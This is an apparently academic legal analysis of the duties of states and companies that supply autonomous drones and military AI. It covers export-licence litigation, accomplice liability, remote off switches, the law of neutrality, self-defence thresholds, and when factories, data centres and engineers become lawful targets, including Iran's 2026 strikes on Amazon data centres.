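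In February 2024, an appeal court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, after finding a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations. The Supreme Court later ruled that the judges should not have assessed that risk themselves, and ordered the minister to do so within six weeks (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel*, 2025). Exports to Israel stayed suspended in the meantime. The government then told the lower house of parliament that it would keep Israel excluded from the general licence and reassess within six months, because a month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The court's order did not cover Dutch exports of F-35 parts to other countries.

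The Supreme Court also held that a state need not reassess a licence when new information appears. The Arms Trade Treaty only "encourages" it to do so. Joop Voetelink and Marten Zwanenburg, in *A Judicial Compromise* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), criticise the court for relying too heavily on this wording and for leaving out Common Article 1, which might have led it to require a reassessment. But they agree that courts should ask only whether a minister could reasonably have reached the decision.

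These rulings suggest that national courts are more willing to review how a government assessed the risk than to replace its judgement with their own. It would therefore be hard to challenge a decision to supply autonomous drones, but easier to challenge a ministry that ignored its own test results. The Dutch rule on reassessment also suits autonomous systems poorly, because a licence granted for one version of a model may cover quite different behaviour a year later, whereas an F-35 part does much the same thing throughout its life.

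Prosecutors might instead pursue the individuals who supply AI targeting systems. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that people can aid and abet a crime even if their contribution was remote from it in time and place, so a developer can be liable without having been involved in the attack. But the contribution must be substantial, and someone must have actually committed the crime. Under customary law, it may be enough that the developer knew they were assisting a crime. The Rome Statute requires the developer to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is much harder to prove against an engineer who wanted only a contract. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, discuss Lavender and Gospel, software that Israel used to help select targets in Gaza. They reject strict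 liability, which requires no proof of fault, and propose that judges adapt the existing rules on commanders and accomplices.

### Kajander's argument for a permanent link

A supplier of rifles that learns of violations can complain and stop further deliveries, but it cannot disable the rifles it has already delivered. A supplier of autonomous weapons could have built in a way to switch them off. Relying on the ICRC's reading of Common Article 1, Kajander (2020) argues in *Making the Cyber Mercenary*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, that the duty to ensure respect may therefore require suppliers to keep a remote link, which he calls a tether. If a state must do everything reasonable to prevent foreseeable violations, and could easily have included such a link, leaving it out looks like a failure to do so. The supplier has to decide this before delivery because it probably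 cannot add the link later.

Kajander compares three kinds of link between a supplier and the drones it provides, and considers an off switch the most reasonable. Full remote control is the hardest to justify, because it would let the supplier turn the weapons on their owner. Monitoring would let the supplier spy on the recipient's army but could not stop a violation by itself. An off switch is the least intrusive and stops the drones at once, although the supplier would have to learn of violations from other sources.

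Switching off another state's weapons might itself be a use of force, since it directly weakens that state's army. Kajander argues that it should not count as one if the two states had agreed in advance on the conditions for doing so, such as grave breaches of humanitarian law. He suggests a special tribunal to review whether the supplier was entitled to act. Such an agreement could also let the supplier disable the drones in response to violations that the recipient's soldiers committed without using them, which he sees as useful pressure. But switching off a system that protects civilians, such as an air defence battery, would expose them to attack.

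He acknowledges serious drawbacks. Hackers could use the link, and they would know it existed if the law required one. The supplier could exploit it for its own political purposes, and a state that bought its weapons abroad would depend on the goodwill of the states that made them. He likens the weapons to Swiss mercenaries, whom Switzerland could recall if it came under attack. Because the risks differ so much between systems, he would decide for each one whether to require a link. A drone that hunts people might need one, but a stationary missile defence gun might not.

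The argument is weakest where it moves from a duty to use influence to a duty to create it. On the ICRC's reading, a state's duty depends on the means it has, and it is doubtful whether the state must also build new means of control. No state appears to have accepted that it must, and a government that rejects the ICRC's reading has no reason to. But Kajander points out that even on the narrow reading, the duty could apply to a supplier whose link gave it effective control of the drones. On that reading, a supplier could avoid the duty by leaving out the link.

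### Retained control and party status

A link to the supplied system helps the supplier prevent violations, but it may also bring the supplier closer to being a party to the war, as reviewing each strike does. The duty to prevent violations, as the ICRC describes it, does not resolve this tension. A state could comply fully with the duty and become a party by doing so, because party status does not depend on the state's motives.

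But the conflict is not equally sharp for every kind of control. The assessments of party status below are inferences from Wentker's test.

| Arrangement | Help in preventing violations | Effect on party status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits fixed before delivery, with no link | Keeps the drones out of the riskiest places, but cannot respond to new misuse | None |
| Drones that expire unless the supplier renews them | Lets the supplier end its support within months | Very little, if it renews the whole fleet |
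| Off switch without monitoring | Stops the fleet at once, if the supplier learns of violations elsewhere | Very little |
| Monthly strike records | Reveal patterns, but too late to stop a strike | Small, because the supplier gains knowledge but no share in decisions |
| Live monitoring with an off switch | Can stop an attack in progress | Larger, especially if both states treat silence as consent |
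| Approval of each strike | Can stop any strike beforehand | Probably a party, if it checks the targets |

Geographic limits are the simplest way to avoid the conflict. In the invented example, confining all 200 drones to open country would reduce the expected number of mistakes from 8.5 to one. Like other conditions that suppliers set in advance, the limit would not make the supplier a party. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch appeal court thought that if Israel were at war with other countries or groups in the region, the state could in principle license F-35 parts again on condition that Israel did not use the jets in Gaza. The state would have to rely on Israel's promise, because the parts cannot detect where a jet is flying, whereas an autonomous drone's software can include the limit.

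Such limits have weaknesses. Jamming can make a drone misjudge its position, and the recipient's engineers might remove the restriction. The front also moves, and if enemy troops occupy a town inside the excluded area, the recipient will ask the supplier to change the map. A supplier that redraws the map before every offensive is starting to take part in planning them. The supplier could reduce this problem by agreeing on a rule beforehand, for example that the drones may search a town only after the recipient has certified that the civilians have left. The recipient would then apply the rule itself, but the supplier would have to trust the recipient's certificates.

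Expiry dates and monthly records would let the supplier check whether its trust was justified without taking part in operations. It could compare the strikes with the certificates and refuse to renew the drones if the recipient had lied. But if the records showed repeated strikes on petrol stations and the supplier renewed the drones anyway, it would have the knowledge that Article 16 requires.

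## What the law of neutrality forbids a supplier

A state that supplies drones to one side in a war may break the law of neutrality even if it is not a party to the war and has not assisted an unlawful attack. This law limits the help outside states may give either side in a war between states. Most of its written rules come from two 1907 treaties, Hague Convention V on land war and Hague Convention XIII on naval war. Lawyers generally accept that these treaties express customary law, which also binds states that never joined them.

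### The rules of 1907

The conventions call a state at war a belligerent. On the traditional view, which Tang (2026) defends in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, every other state is neutral automatically, without declaring anything. Five rules matter most to a supplier:

- A neutral state may not supply a belligerent, "directly or indirectly", with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever" (Convention XIII, Article 6).
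- It need not stop private exports of arms to either side (Article 7 of both conventions).
- If it does restrict those exports, it must restrict them for both sides alike (Convention V, Article 9).
- It must not let belligerents move troops or supplies across its land, recruit there, or set up military radio stations (Convention V, Articles 2 to 5). Belligerents may not use its ports and waters as a base for naval operations (Convention XIII, Article 5).
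- It may leave both sides free to use its telegraph and telephone cables and radio equipment, whether the state or a company owns them (Convention V, Article 8).

The ban on supply appears only in the naval convention, but lawyers apply it to land war too. Under it, a government violates its neutrality when it delivers drones to an army at war, whether or not the drones are autonomous. The government may still allow a private manufacturer to sell the same drones to the same army.

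### Companies, licences and models

That distinction made more sense in 1907, when private merchants sold arms with little state involvement. Today almost every arms export needs a government licence, and governments often pay for the weapons as well. Schmid (2024), in *Optional but not qualified*, calls the conventions' separation of public and private actors outdated.

Tang argues that Article 7 protects only a government that stays passive. Supplying something means making it available, which a state can do indirectly by helping or endorsing a private seller. Tang's main example is Microsoft, which warned Ukraine about Russian malware with the endorsement of US officials. On this reading, the United States probably breached its neutrality but could probably justify the breach. Some neutral states have also treated paying for weapons as a problem. Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained when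 the European Union voted money for lethal aid to Ukraine.

It is hard to say how much state involvement turns a private sale into state supply. Tang writes that "mere approval" by the state can be enough, but also that an export licence does not necessarily show partiality. If a licence counted as supply, Article 7 would protect almost nothing. It seems more workable to ask what the government added to the sale. A manufacturer that sells drones under rules that apply equally to both sides is making a private export. The sale becomes indirect state supply if the defence ministry pays for the drones or waives a rule for one side only. For an AI company, a government research grant from five years ago should not matter, but a government contract to adapt its model to the recipient's war should.

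A state can breach neutrality by paying a company to support the recipient, even if the company's daily choices are not attributable to the state. The state has still paid for military help to one side.

Lawyers also disagree about whether software is war material. Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argued in 2019 that malware is closer to a communication than to a weapon, partly because a neutral state could hardly distinguish it from other traffic crossing its networks. Tang replies that what a duty covers does not depend on how hard it is to enforce, and would instead ask whether the item has a tangible effect on the military conduct of the war. AI tools that guide drones, organise supplies or analyse battlefield data could all count as war material under that test.

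Tang supports the test with the French contraband list of 1939–40, which included maps, papers and machinery. The list is weak evidence, because contraband lists covered private cargoes that a belligerent could seize at sea, and neutral states were free to let their merchants ship such goods. Swiss law has a narrower definition, which covers equipment designed or modified for combat and not generally used by civilians. A model trained to recognise tanks would meet this definition, but a general-purpose language model probably would not, even if a commander used it to plan an offensive. The Swiss definition is easier to apply, because officials can examine a product before export but cannot foresee its effect on a war.

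Cordey and Kohler (2021), in *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace*, argue that giving one belligerent military intelligence about the other violates neutrality. During the First World War, a Swiss military court reached that conclusion about two colonels who had regularly passed the Swiss army's daily intelligence briefings to the Central Powers. The US Navy's legal handbook also treats any transmission of information about military operations to a belligerent as inconsistent with neutrality. On this view, a state that sent general information about enemy vehicles for the recipient's target library would violate neutrality, though it would not become a party to the war.

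Timing matters more for software than for hardware. Tang notes that even failing to halt existing contracts may become a breach once the customer goes to war. A government that delivered drones in peacetime has finished supplying them. But if it also agreed to send a new AI model every month, each delivery is a new supply, and on the strict view it would have to stop when the war began.

### The Alabama and a ship that sails itself

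In 1862, during the American Civil War, a shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, built a fast steamer for the Confederacy. The US minister in London gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose. While officials were still considering the evidence, the ship left on what looked like a sea trial and did not return. It took on guns in the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed more than sixty American merchant ships.

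In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other Confederate cruisers. The two governments had agreed on rules for the case that required a neutral to use due diligence to stop anyone from equipping such ships on its territory. The arbitrators held that this diligence must be in proportion to the danger to the belligerent, and that the weakness of Britain's own laws did not excuse it.

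Convention XIII made this a general rule. Article 8 requires a neutral government to use the means at its disposal to prevent the fitting out or arming of any vessel that it has reason to believe will take part in hostile operations against a state with which it is at peace. The government must also try to stop a vessel meant for such operations from leaving if it was adapted for war, even partly, on the government's territory.

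This is hard to reconcile with the freedom to export arms. In 1822 the US Supreme Court held that sending an armed ship abroad for sale was an ordinary commercial venture, which the law of nations did not forbid. The law has therefore traditionally distinguished between ships exported as goods and ships sent out to fight. Officials could usually tell which a ship was from its crew, guns and orders.

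Suppose a private shipyard in a neutral country builds an uncrewed boat that can find and attack ships by itself. A navy at war buys it. The boat leaves port with its targeting software locked, sails 1,500 nautical miles to the war zone, and starts looking for targets when an officer of that navy sends it a code.

The shipyard can argue that it only delivered the boat. The boat could not attack anyone when it left, and the buyer took control of it at sea. If the yard had shipped the same boat as cargo on a freighter, Article 7 would have covered the sale.

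But the *Alabama* could not attack anyone when it left either, because it had no guns. This boat already carries its weapons and needs only a message to unlock them. The second part of Article 8 covers vessels adapted only partly for war, so a software lock does not take the boat outside it. Nor does the lack of a crew, because Article 8 covers "any vessel", although many definitions of a warship require a crew. The better view is that the neutral government must stop the boat if it has reason to believe that the boat will sail straight into the war. The shipyard's argument would be much stronger if the boat first went to the buyer's home port and the navy took it into service there.

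The result is a little odd because it depends on whether the boat travels on a ship or by itself, but it fits the rule's purpose of keeping neutral territory from becoming the starting point of an attack. The 1923 draft rules on air warfare, which states never adopted, included a similar duty for aircraft. Under those rules, two hundred drones in crates would be a private export, but the neutral state would have to stop the same drones from flying themselves to the front.

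Autonomy makes the duty harder to carry out. A boat might leave as an ocean survey vessel and receive its targeting model by satellite a week later, so an inspector in port would find nothing wrong. The Geneva arbitrators' standard would require more care because the danger is greater, but Article 8 requires only what the government has the means to do, and few governments can examine a boat's software. Military manuals still rely heavily on the traditional law of neutrality at sea (Farrant 2014, *Modern Maritime Neutrality Law*).

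### Whether neutrality still binds

The 1907 rules were written when states could lawfully go to war, long before the UN Charter. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that neutrality, "whatever its content", applies to all international armed conflicts, subject to the Charter. The Court did not say what that content now is, and lawyers hold three main views.

| View | Drones for the victim of aggression | Drones for the aggressor | If it is unclear who the aggressor is |
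| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict neutrality | Breach, unless the supplier has a separate legal excuse | Breach | Breach |
| Qualified neutrality | Lawful | Breach | Breach |
| Optional neutrality | Lawful, unless the supplier has committed itself to neutrality | Unlawful, as help with aggression | The supplier risks having helped the aggressor |

Tang defends strict neutrality. The drafters of the 1907 rules recognised only two positions, taking part in a war or staying neutral, and they wanted to keep wars from spreading. Nothing in the UN Charter obliges a state to arm the victim, so a state can obey both the Charter and the law of neutrality. Tang also argues that collective self-defence is an exception to the ban on force, and supplying arms is not normally a use of force. Those who think the law has changed therefore have to prove it. The governments that have armed Ukraine have said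 little about neutrality, so it is hard to read their conduct as a claim that the old duty has ended.

In Articles of War's *"Strict" versus "Qualified" Neutrality*, Schmitt defends qualified neutrality, the view that a neutral state may favour the victim when the aggression is clear. He maintains that a state is either a belligerent or neutral, with nothing in between. The idea of qualified neutrality goes back at least to the Second World War, when the United States armed Britain before entering the war and still described itself as neutral. In 2007 the German scholar Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg wrote that states which armed a belligerent had simply been lucky to escape punishment, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 he concluded that the law could no longer stop neutrals from supplying the victim of aggression.

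Schmid regards qualified neutrality as illogical because the Charter bans force between states. Any war between them therefore begins with a violation, so the exception for helping victims of aggression would be available whenever neutrality applies. Limiting it to "flagrant" aggression would let powerful states decide which victims deserve help. She prefers optional neutrality, under which most states may choose to be "non-belligerent", meaning neither neutral nor a party to the war. They may then arm the victim, but may not call themselves neutral while doing so. States that have committed themselves permanently to neutrality, such as Switzerland and Austria, do not have this choice. Ebbers (2026) also adopts the optional view in *The shifting concepts of neutrality and non-belligerency in the 21st century*, after studying German and Austrian practice.

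The few court decisions favour the strict view. In 2003 the Irish High Court rejected the argument that neutrality was optional. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court found serious legal objections to the government's decision to let US and British forces use German territory and airspace for the Iraq war. The case concerned an army officer who refused to work on military software because he feared it would support that war. Schmid accepts that state practice is inconclusive, but points out that the Geneva Conventions mention "neutral or non-belligerent Powers".

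Tang's article does not appear to have a published reply, though Schmid had already answered part of it. Tang fears that without a strict rule, each state would decide for itself who the victim is. But Tang would also excuse a state that helps the victim of a grave violation, such as aggression, as taking a collective countermeasure, and that state would still have to judge who the victim is. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful step that a state takes in response to another state's breach. Schmid adds that it is uncertain whether states may take countermeasures on behalf of others at all. If they may, the excuse would be available about as often as the exception that Tang rejects.

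Wentker (2024), in *The Armed Attack Exception to Neutrality in International Peace and Security Law*, avoids some of this by arguing that, under the modern system, the duties of neutrality never barred states from helping the victim of an armed attack. His argument for the exception does not depend on counting what states have done.

The dispute has limited practical importance for a supplier of autonomous drones. None of the three views allows a state to arm an aggressor, and all of them offer some way to justify arming Ukraine. They differ most over wars in which both sides can plausibly claim self-defence, where only strict neutrality gives the supplier a simple answer.

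### What a breach allows the other side to do

Before 1945 a belligerent could sometimes answer a serious breach of neutrality by attacking the neutral state, but the UN Charter now forbids that. As Tang explains, the injured state may protest, claim reparation, or take countermeasures that involve no force. If the supplier's government had delivered the drones unlawfully, the neighbour might demand that it stop, claim compensation, and suspend an aviation agreement between the two countries until it did. The suspension would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. No state has openly taken countermeasures over a breach of neutrality since 1945, so there is little practice to guide states.

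A state that breaks the law of neutrality by supplying a belligerent remains neutral, because only neutral states owe the duty it broke. It must still keep the recipient's recruiters and supply convoys off its territory, and the recipient's enemy must still respect that territory.

Some military manuals allow a belligerent to use force when its enemy is operating from neutral territory. According to Kudrin (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran War*, it may use the force necessary to end a serious violation if the neutral cannot or will not end it and there is no feasible alternative in time. Britain's manual instead treats the traditional law of neutrality as largely superseded by the Charter. Even the more permissive rule would not help the neighbour after a completed transfer, because once the drones have left, there is nothing on the supplier's soil to stop.

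### The Gulf states and the American bases

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 has been the hardest recent test of these rules. Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all host American forces. A month before the war, Saudi Arabia told Iran it would not let anyone use its territory or airspace for military action. Kuwait said it was not a party to any regional conflict, and the Emirates promised not to give logistical support or allow hostile action against Iran from their territory.

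Iran did not accept that this kept them out of the war. Its officials said any territory or airspace supporting the attackers was a legitimate target, and Iran invoked self-defence in a letter to the UN secretary-general. It struck the bases and, according to Kudrin, airports, hotels and a desalination plant. Grinstein (2026) reported in *Iran has struck 14 Middle Eastern nations since the war began* that by late July it had struck 14 countries in the region, many of which had been friendly with it before the war. Stephen (2026) reported in *US avoids all-out war, but why is the Gulf paying the price* that the Gulf states were still under attack in mid-November.

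Lawyers disagreed about the hosts' legal status. Kudrin thinks that a host stays neutral if it prevents offensive use of its territory, but doubts that it can prevent such use once foreign troops, command systems and supplies are permanently in place. Redaelli and Bultrini think that formal neutrality was never a realistic option, because the hosts would have had to close the bases and intern the American troops. They classify states that let the bases support the war as non-belligerents. On the strict view that category does not exist, so such a host would be a neutral in breach of its duties.

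Under any of these positions, hosting the bases does not by itself make a state a party to the war. Redaelli and Bultrini conclude that Iran may respond to logistical support with countermeasures but not with force. They think it may use force against a base whose launch, command or support functions are indispensable to attacks on Iran.

The hosts also had to defend themselves, which neutrality allows. But Kudrin points out that their air defences share data and equipment with American ones. A Qatari interceptor that stops a missile over Al Udeid, the main American air base in Qatar, protects both Qatari territory and the tanker aircraft that sustain the American campaign.

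Whether the hosts could lawfully support the campaign depends largely on who was the aggressor. Redaelli and Bultrini report that most international lawyers reject the American claim of self-defence. If those lawyers are right, the hosts could not lawfully help on any of the three views of neutrality. If the American claim were sound, the hosts could have helped under either qualified or optional neutrality.

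### A belligerent's AI system on neutral servers

A server that runs a targeting model can support a distant war much as a military base does, so countries that hope to host large data centres will face a new form of the Gulf states' problem. A host country might rent a building to a foreign army, let a private cloud company sell services to it, or run the model for it on government computers.

The rented building is the easiest case to assess. Article 3 of Convention V bars belligerents from using radio stations or similar installations that they set up on neutral territory before the war, if these are purely military and closed to the public. Kudrin applies the article to military bases in general, which stretches a text about communications. The article fits a command centre better than a runway, and it fits an army's private server hall very well if the servers send targets to drones.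 The neutral state must not allow this use, even if it agreed to the lease years earlier.

Article 8 of Convention V lets a neutral state leave telephone cables open to both sides, and the same rule would cover a cloud company's services where they work like a cable. Email fits that description, and storage of supply records probably does too. The comparison is weaker when a model on the company's servers identifies a truck and returns the result to a drone in flight, because the server produces the message that leads to the strike instead of carrying one that someone else wrote. It is weaker still when an AI agent attacks the enemy's networks from those servers. The Tallinn Manual, a 2017 statement by international experts on the law of cyber operations, concludes that a neutral state may not knowingly let the parties conduct hostile operations from computer infrastructure on its territory.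 The more the server does during an attack, the less Article 8 should protect the neutral state that hosts it.

The word "knowingly" matters because a cloud company may be unable to see what its customers run, and its government knows even less. The *Alabama* case suggests that the government must investigate promptly once the other belligerent presents credible evidence. A customer can copy a model to another country within hours, so a delay like the one at Birkenhead would defeat the rule. A government could prepare by requiring cloud companies to report contracts with foreign armed forces, and it has a practical reason to do so now that Iran has struck data centres in the Gulf.

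Article 9 also requires a neutral to make sure that private owners of cables and radio equipment treat both sides alike. If that rule extends to cloud services, a neutral would have to make a company host planning agents for both armies or for neither. Few governments would accept that today, and custom has probably not extended the article that far.

If the government runs the model on its own computers, neither Article 7 nor Article 8 offers it much protection, because it is providing military help itself. On the strict view, that breaches its neutrality even if it takes no part in any decision about an attack. A state that wants to stay neutral therefore has to stop well before it might become a party to the war.

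### Wars with armed groups

The law of neutrality applies only to wars between states. If a government is fighting rebels, neutrality law does not limit what outside states may supply to it, although the rules on arms exports and assistance still do. A state that supplies the rebels breaches the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, which the International Court of Justice applied when it ruled against American support for the contras.

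The *Alabama* fought in a civil war, but under the law of the time the rules of neutrality applied because Britain had recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent in 1861. States no longer use that kind of recognition.

The law of neutrality can still apply if a civil war becomes a war between states. On the ICRC's approach, the conflict becomes international if another state gains overall control of the rebels. On the strict view of neutrality, every outside state must then stop supplying war material to either side. A third country that had lawfully been sending the government drones and monthly software updates would, on that view, have to stop. This duty could arise before the country learned that the conflict had become international.

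## What an adversary may lawfully do to a supplier

If protests and claims for compensation don't satisfy the neighbour, it may want to bomb the factory that built the drones. An attack would have to be lawful under both the UN Charter, which determines whether the neighbour may use force on the supplier's territory at all, and humanitarian law, which determines which people and buildings it may hit there. Governments that threaten suppliers tend to mention only the factory, but the fact that it makes weapons is not enough to justify using force on the supplier's territory.

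### When the supply of arms is an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this. Without the Council's authorisation, the neighbour may bomb the supplier only if the supplier has carried out an armed attack or someone else's attack legally counts as the supplier's own.

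The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) is the leading judgment on whether sending weapons can be an armed attack. The United States argued that it had backed the contras to defend El Salvador, whose rebels were allegedly receiving weapons from Nicaragua. The court held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, though not by merely sending them money. But it held that "the provision of arms to the opposition" in another state is not an armed attack on that state. Therefore, even if Nicaragua had armed El Salvador's rebels, neither El Salvador nor the United States could lawfully have responded with force.

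The two findings are consistent because the court counted only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, judging gravity by scale and effects. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if they do as much damage as regular troops would, but arming a group that is already there is not.

Robert Jennings, the British judge, dissented. He agreed that supplying arms is not an armed attack by itself, but thought it could be an important part of one when the supplier was involved in other ways. He also considered it dangerous to deny victims a forcible reply when the Security Council could not protect them. The United States goes further and maintains that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. That view would help a government fighting rebels who receive two hundred drones a month from a neighbouring state, but it would also give many more governments grounds to bomb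 one another. Most lawyers follow the court.

The judgment concerned rebels, but if a shipment to rebels is not an armed attack, the same shipment to a government is unlikely to be one. Recent writing is of little help, because Wentker and colleagues deliberately left this question out of their Chatham House paper.

Autonomy does not change the result for a completed transfer, since the recipient's forces still launch the drones. It could matter if the drones deliver themselves. Flying drones from the supplier's territory to a rebel camp, where they wait for orders, is still a delivery, but the supplier has launched an attack if the drones start searching for targets as soon as they cross the border.

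### Helping the victim and helping the aggressor

Article 51 covers collective self-defence, so a state may fight for the victim of an armed attack if the victim asks it to. A state that could lawfully send its own bombers may also take the smaller step of supplying drones. The attacker gains no right to use force in response, even if the supplier has become a party to the war.

This justification applies only while the victim's own defence remains necessary and proportionate. If the victim drives the invader out and then uses the drones to conquer part of the invader's country, a supplier that keeps sending drones can no longer rely on Article 51.

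If the recipient is the aggressor, supplying it cannot be collective self-defence, and the supplier is probably assisting aggression. The victim still may not bomb the supplier for sending arms alone. Ukraine has attacked the plant at Yelabuga, inside Russia, that builds Iranian-designed drones, but on the court's reasoning, Iran's deliveries did not entitle Ukraine to bomb the factories in Iran. North Korea went further than Iran by sending soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. If that was an armed attack, Ukraine may in principle use force against North Korea, but only as much as it needs to stop the attack.

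Each side usually claims to be the victim, and courts rarely rule in time. In March 2022, however, 141 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that deplored Russia's "aggression" against Ukraine.

### Drones that the supplier still controls

If the supplier's officers launch the drones from their command centre on behalf of an aggressor, the strikes are the supplier's own conduct. A large enough strike would be an armed attack, and the victim could lawfully use force against the command centre if that were necessary to stop the drones. If the officers were instead helping the victim of aggression at its request, they would be acting in collective self-defence.

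The law is less certain when the aggressor's soldiers launch the drones and an officer of the supplier confirms each target. The officer's work probably makes the supplier a party under Wentker's test, but no court has decided whether it is also an armed attack. The better argument is that it can be, because a spotter who directs another army's guns takes part in firing them. A supplier that has an off switch and never uses it may breach a duty to prevent violations, but it has not attacked anyone by leaving the drones on.

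Drones can also hit unintended targets. Buchan concludes that a state can use force without intending to, but this does not settle whether a mistake can be an armed attack. In 1986, the International Court of Justice left open the possibility that intention matters. It could not say whether raids from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks, partly because it knew too little about the motives behind them.

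The court went further in 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States about attacks on Gulf shipping in the 1980s. A missile had struck an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The court observed that the missile, fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that ship and could only have been programmed to hit some target in those waters. The court was deciding whether the missile was an attack on the United States. It was not holding that every attack must be aimed at a particular object, a rule that would exclude almost all uses of autonomous weapons. A commander who sends drones to hunt trucks in a neighbouring country intends to attack that country, even without knowing which trucks they will find.

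A drone that strays into a third country is closer to an accident. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish and NATO officials concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, and nobody treated it as an armed attack by Ukraine. Force in response to a single mistake would also be hard to justify as necessary, because there is no continuing attack to stop. A supplier that runs the drones itself would lose much of this protection if it let them keep flying after learning that they repeatedly crossed the border.

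### Measures short of force

A government that is not allowed to use force against a supplier can still take countermeasures, as it can in response to a breach of neutrality. Under the 1986 judgment, only the victim state could take countermeasures in response to arms supplies.

Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach of international law, so Russia cannot use them to punish lawful help to Ukraine. It can still use retorsion, meaning unfriendly steps that break no legal obligation, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to buy the supplier's goods.

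### Factories, data centres and engineers

Once the neighbour bombs the supplier's factory, humanitarian law applies between the two states, whether or not the Charter allowed the attack. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. Otherwise it is a civilian object. A working arms factory normally meets both conditions.

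Technology companies are harder to classify. The ICRC holds that they and their employees are civilian by default, and lose protection only through particular activities or uses of their property. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of SIPRI, writing on 26 October 2026, note that many companies selling military AI are new to the market and encountering humanitarian law for the first time. These companies' long involvement after delivery makes it more likely that some of their staff will help with particular attacks.

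In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt argue that a cloud company's contract with an army does not make its buildings lawful targets. A particular data centre can be targeted only if it serves the armed forces now or is certain to do so later. They consider the first condition fairly easy to meet, and a centre that runs AI for military operations or stores intelligence meets it. Training a model there before the war is not enough, because destroying the centre afterwards would gain the attacker nothing. If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian.

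Most data centres serve many customers at once. On the prevailing view, military use makes the whole building a military objective. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm, but the ICRC does. On its view, the attacker must weigh that damage against the military gain and choose a less destructive method if it can, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the army's access. The military gain may be very small if other centres hold copies of what is destroyed.

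The defending state's own choices also affect the risk to civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine that risk in war. A supplier that runs its drone model in the same data centre as a bank's records puts the bank's customers at risk.

Engineers are civilians unless they belong to the armed forces, and an enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions:

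- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy.
- It causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- The person does it to support one party against another.

Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon applies these conditions to Palantir's staff in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). She concludes that most of them remain protected, including engineers who maintain its general AI infrastructure. Those who operate its targeting software during a campaign may lose that protection, even if they do not know which strikes will follow. This goes a little beyond the guidance, which links the act to a specific operation, because a campaign of many months is not very specific.

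Schmitt would ask how critical a person's work is to the fighting. After Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, he argued that some weapons matter more than others and that such scientists might be lawful targets. The guidance rejects indispensability as a test. Keskin Kalyon warns that Schmitt's approach could allow attacks on any specialist whose knowledge an army needs, which would include nearly everyone who writes the software for an autonomous weapon.

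The table applies these rules to the invented supplier, assuming that it and the neighbour are already at war with each other.

| Person or place | Lawful target? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory that builds the drones | Yes | Its output goes to the front |
| Data centre that runs the drones' model during attacks | Yes | It contributes to current operations |
| Data centre that only trained the model before delivery | No, unless the military will use it again | Destroying it gives no definite advantage |
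| Engineer who designed the recognition software | No | Designing weapons builds general capacity |
| Engineer who confirms targets for the recipient's crews | Yes, while doing so | The work is part of particular attacks |
| Officer in the supplier's army | Yes, at any time unless wounded, captured or surrendering | Combatants are lawful targets |

An attack on the factory may still lawfully kill the software designer if the expected civilian deaths are not excessive. The engineer who confirms targets regains protection from attack after stopping work. Critics call this a revolving door, but if protection were lost permanently, the enemy could lawfully kill a technician at home for a single night's work. Engineers near the front are also at risk because they work beside soldiers and equipment that the enemy may attack. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR),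 predicts that armies will need more such staff there.

### Iran's strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a drone that struck nearby. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the strikes as the first known direct military attack on one of the large American cloud companies. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres there were still not working normally on 11 March.

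According to Just Security, Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's operations and intelligence work. This fails as a legal argument because an attacker must establish that a building is a military objective before striking it.

Iran might have had a better argument, which it did not make publicly, that the centres served American forces. Those forces use Amazon's cloud and AI that runs on it. AI for urgent operations also works faster on nearby computers, which would be a reason to use centres in the Gulf. But the Just Security article found no public evidence that any of the armies used them. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. If the centres had no military use and were not about to acquire one, the strikes were unlawful attacks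 on civilian objects. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) likewise accepts that such centres can be military objectives but finds that the public record does not show these strikes were lawful.

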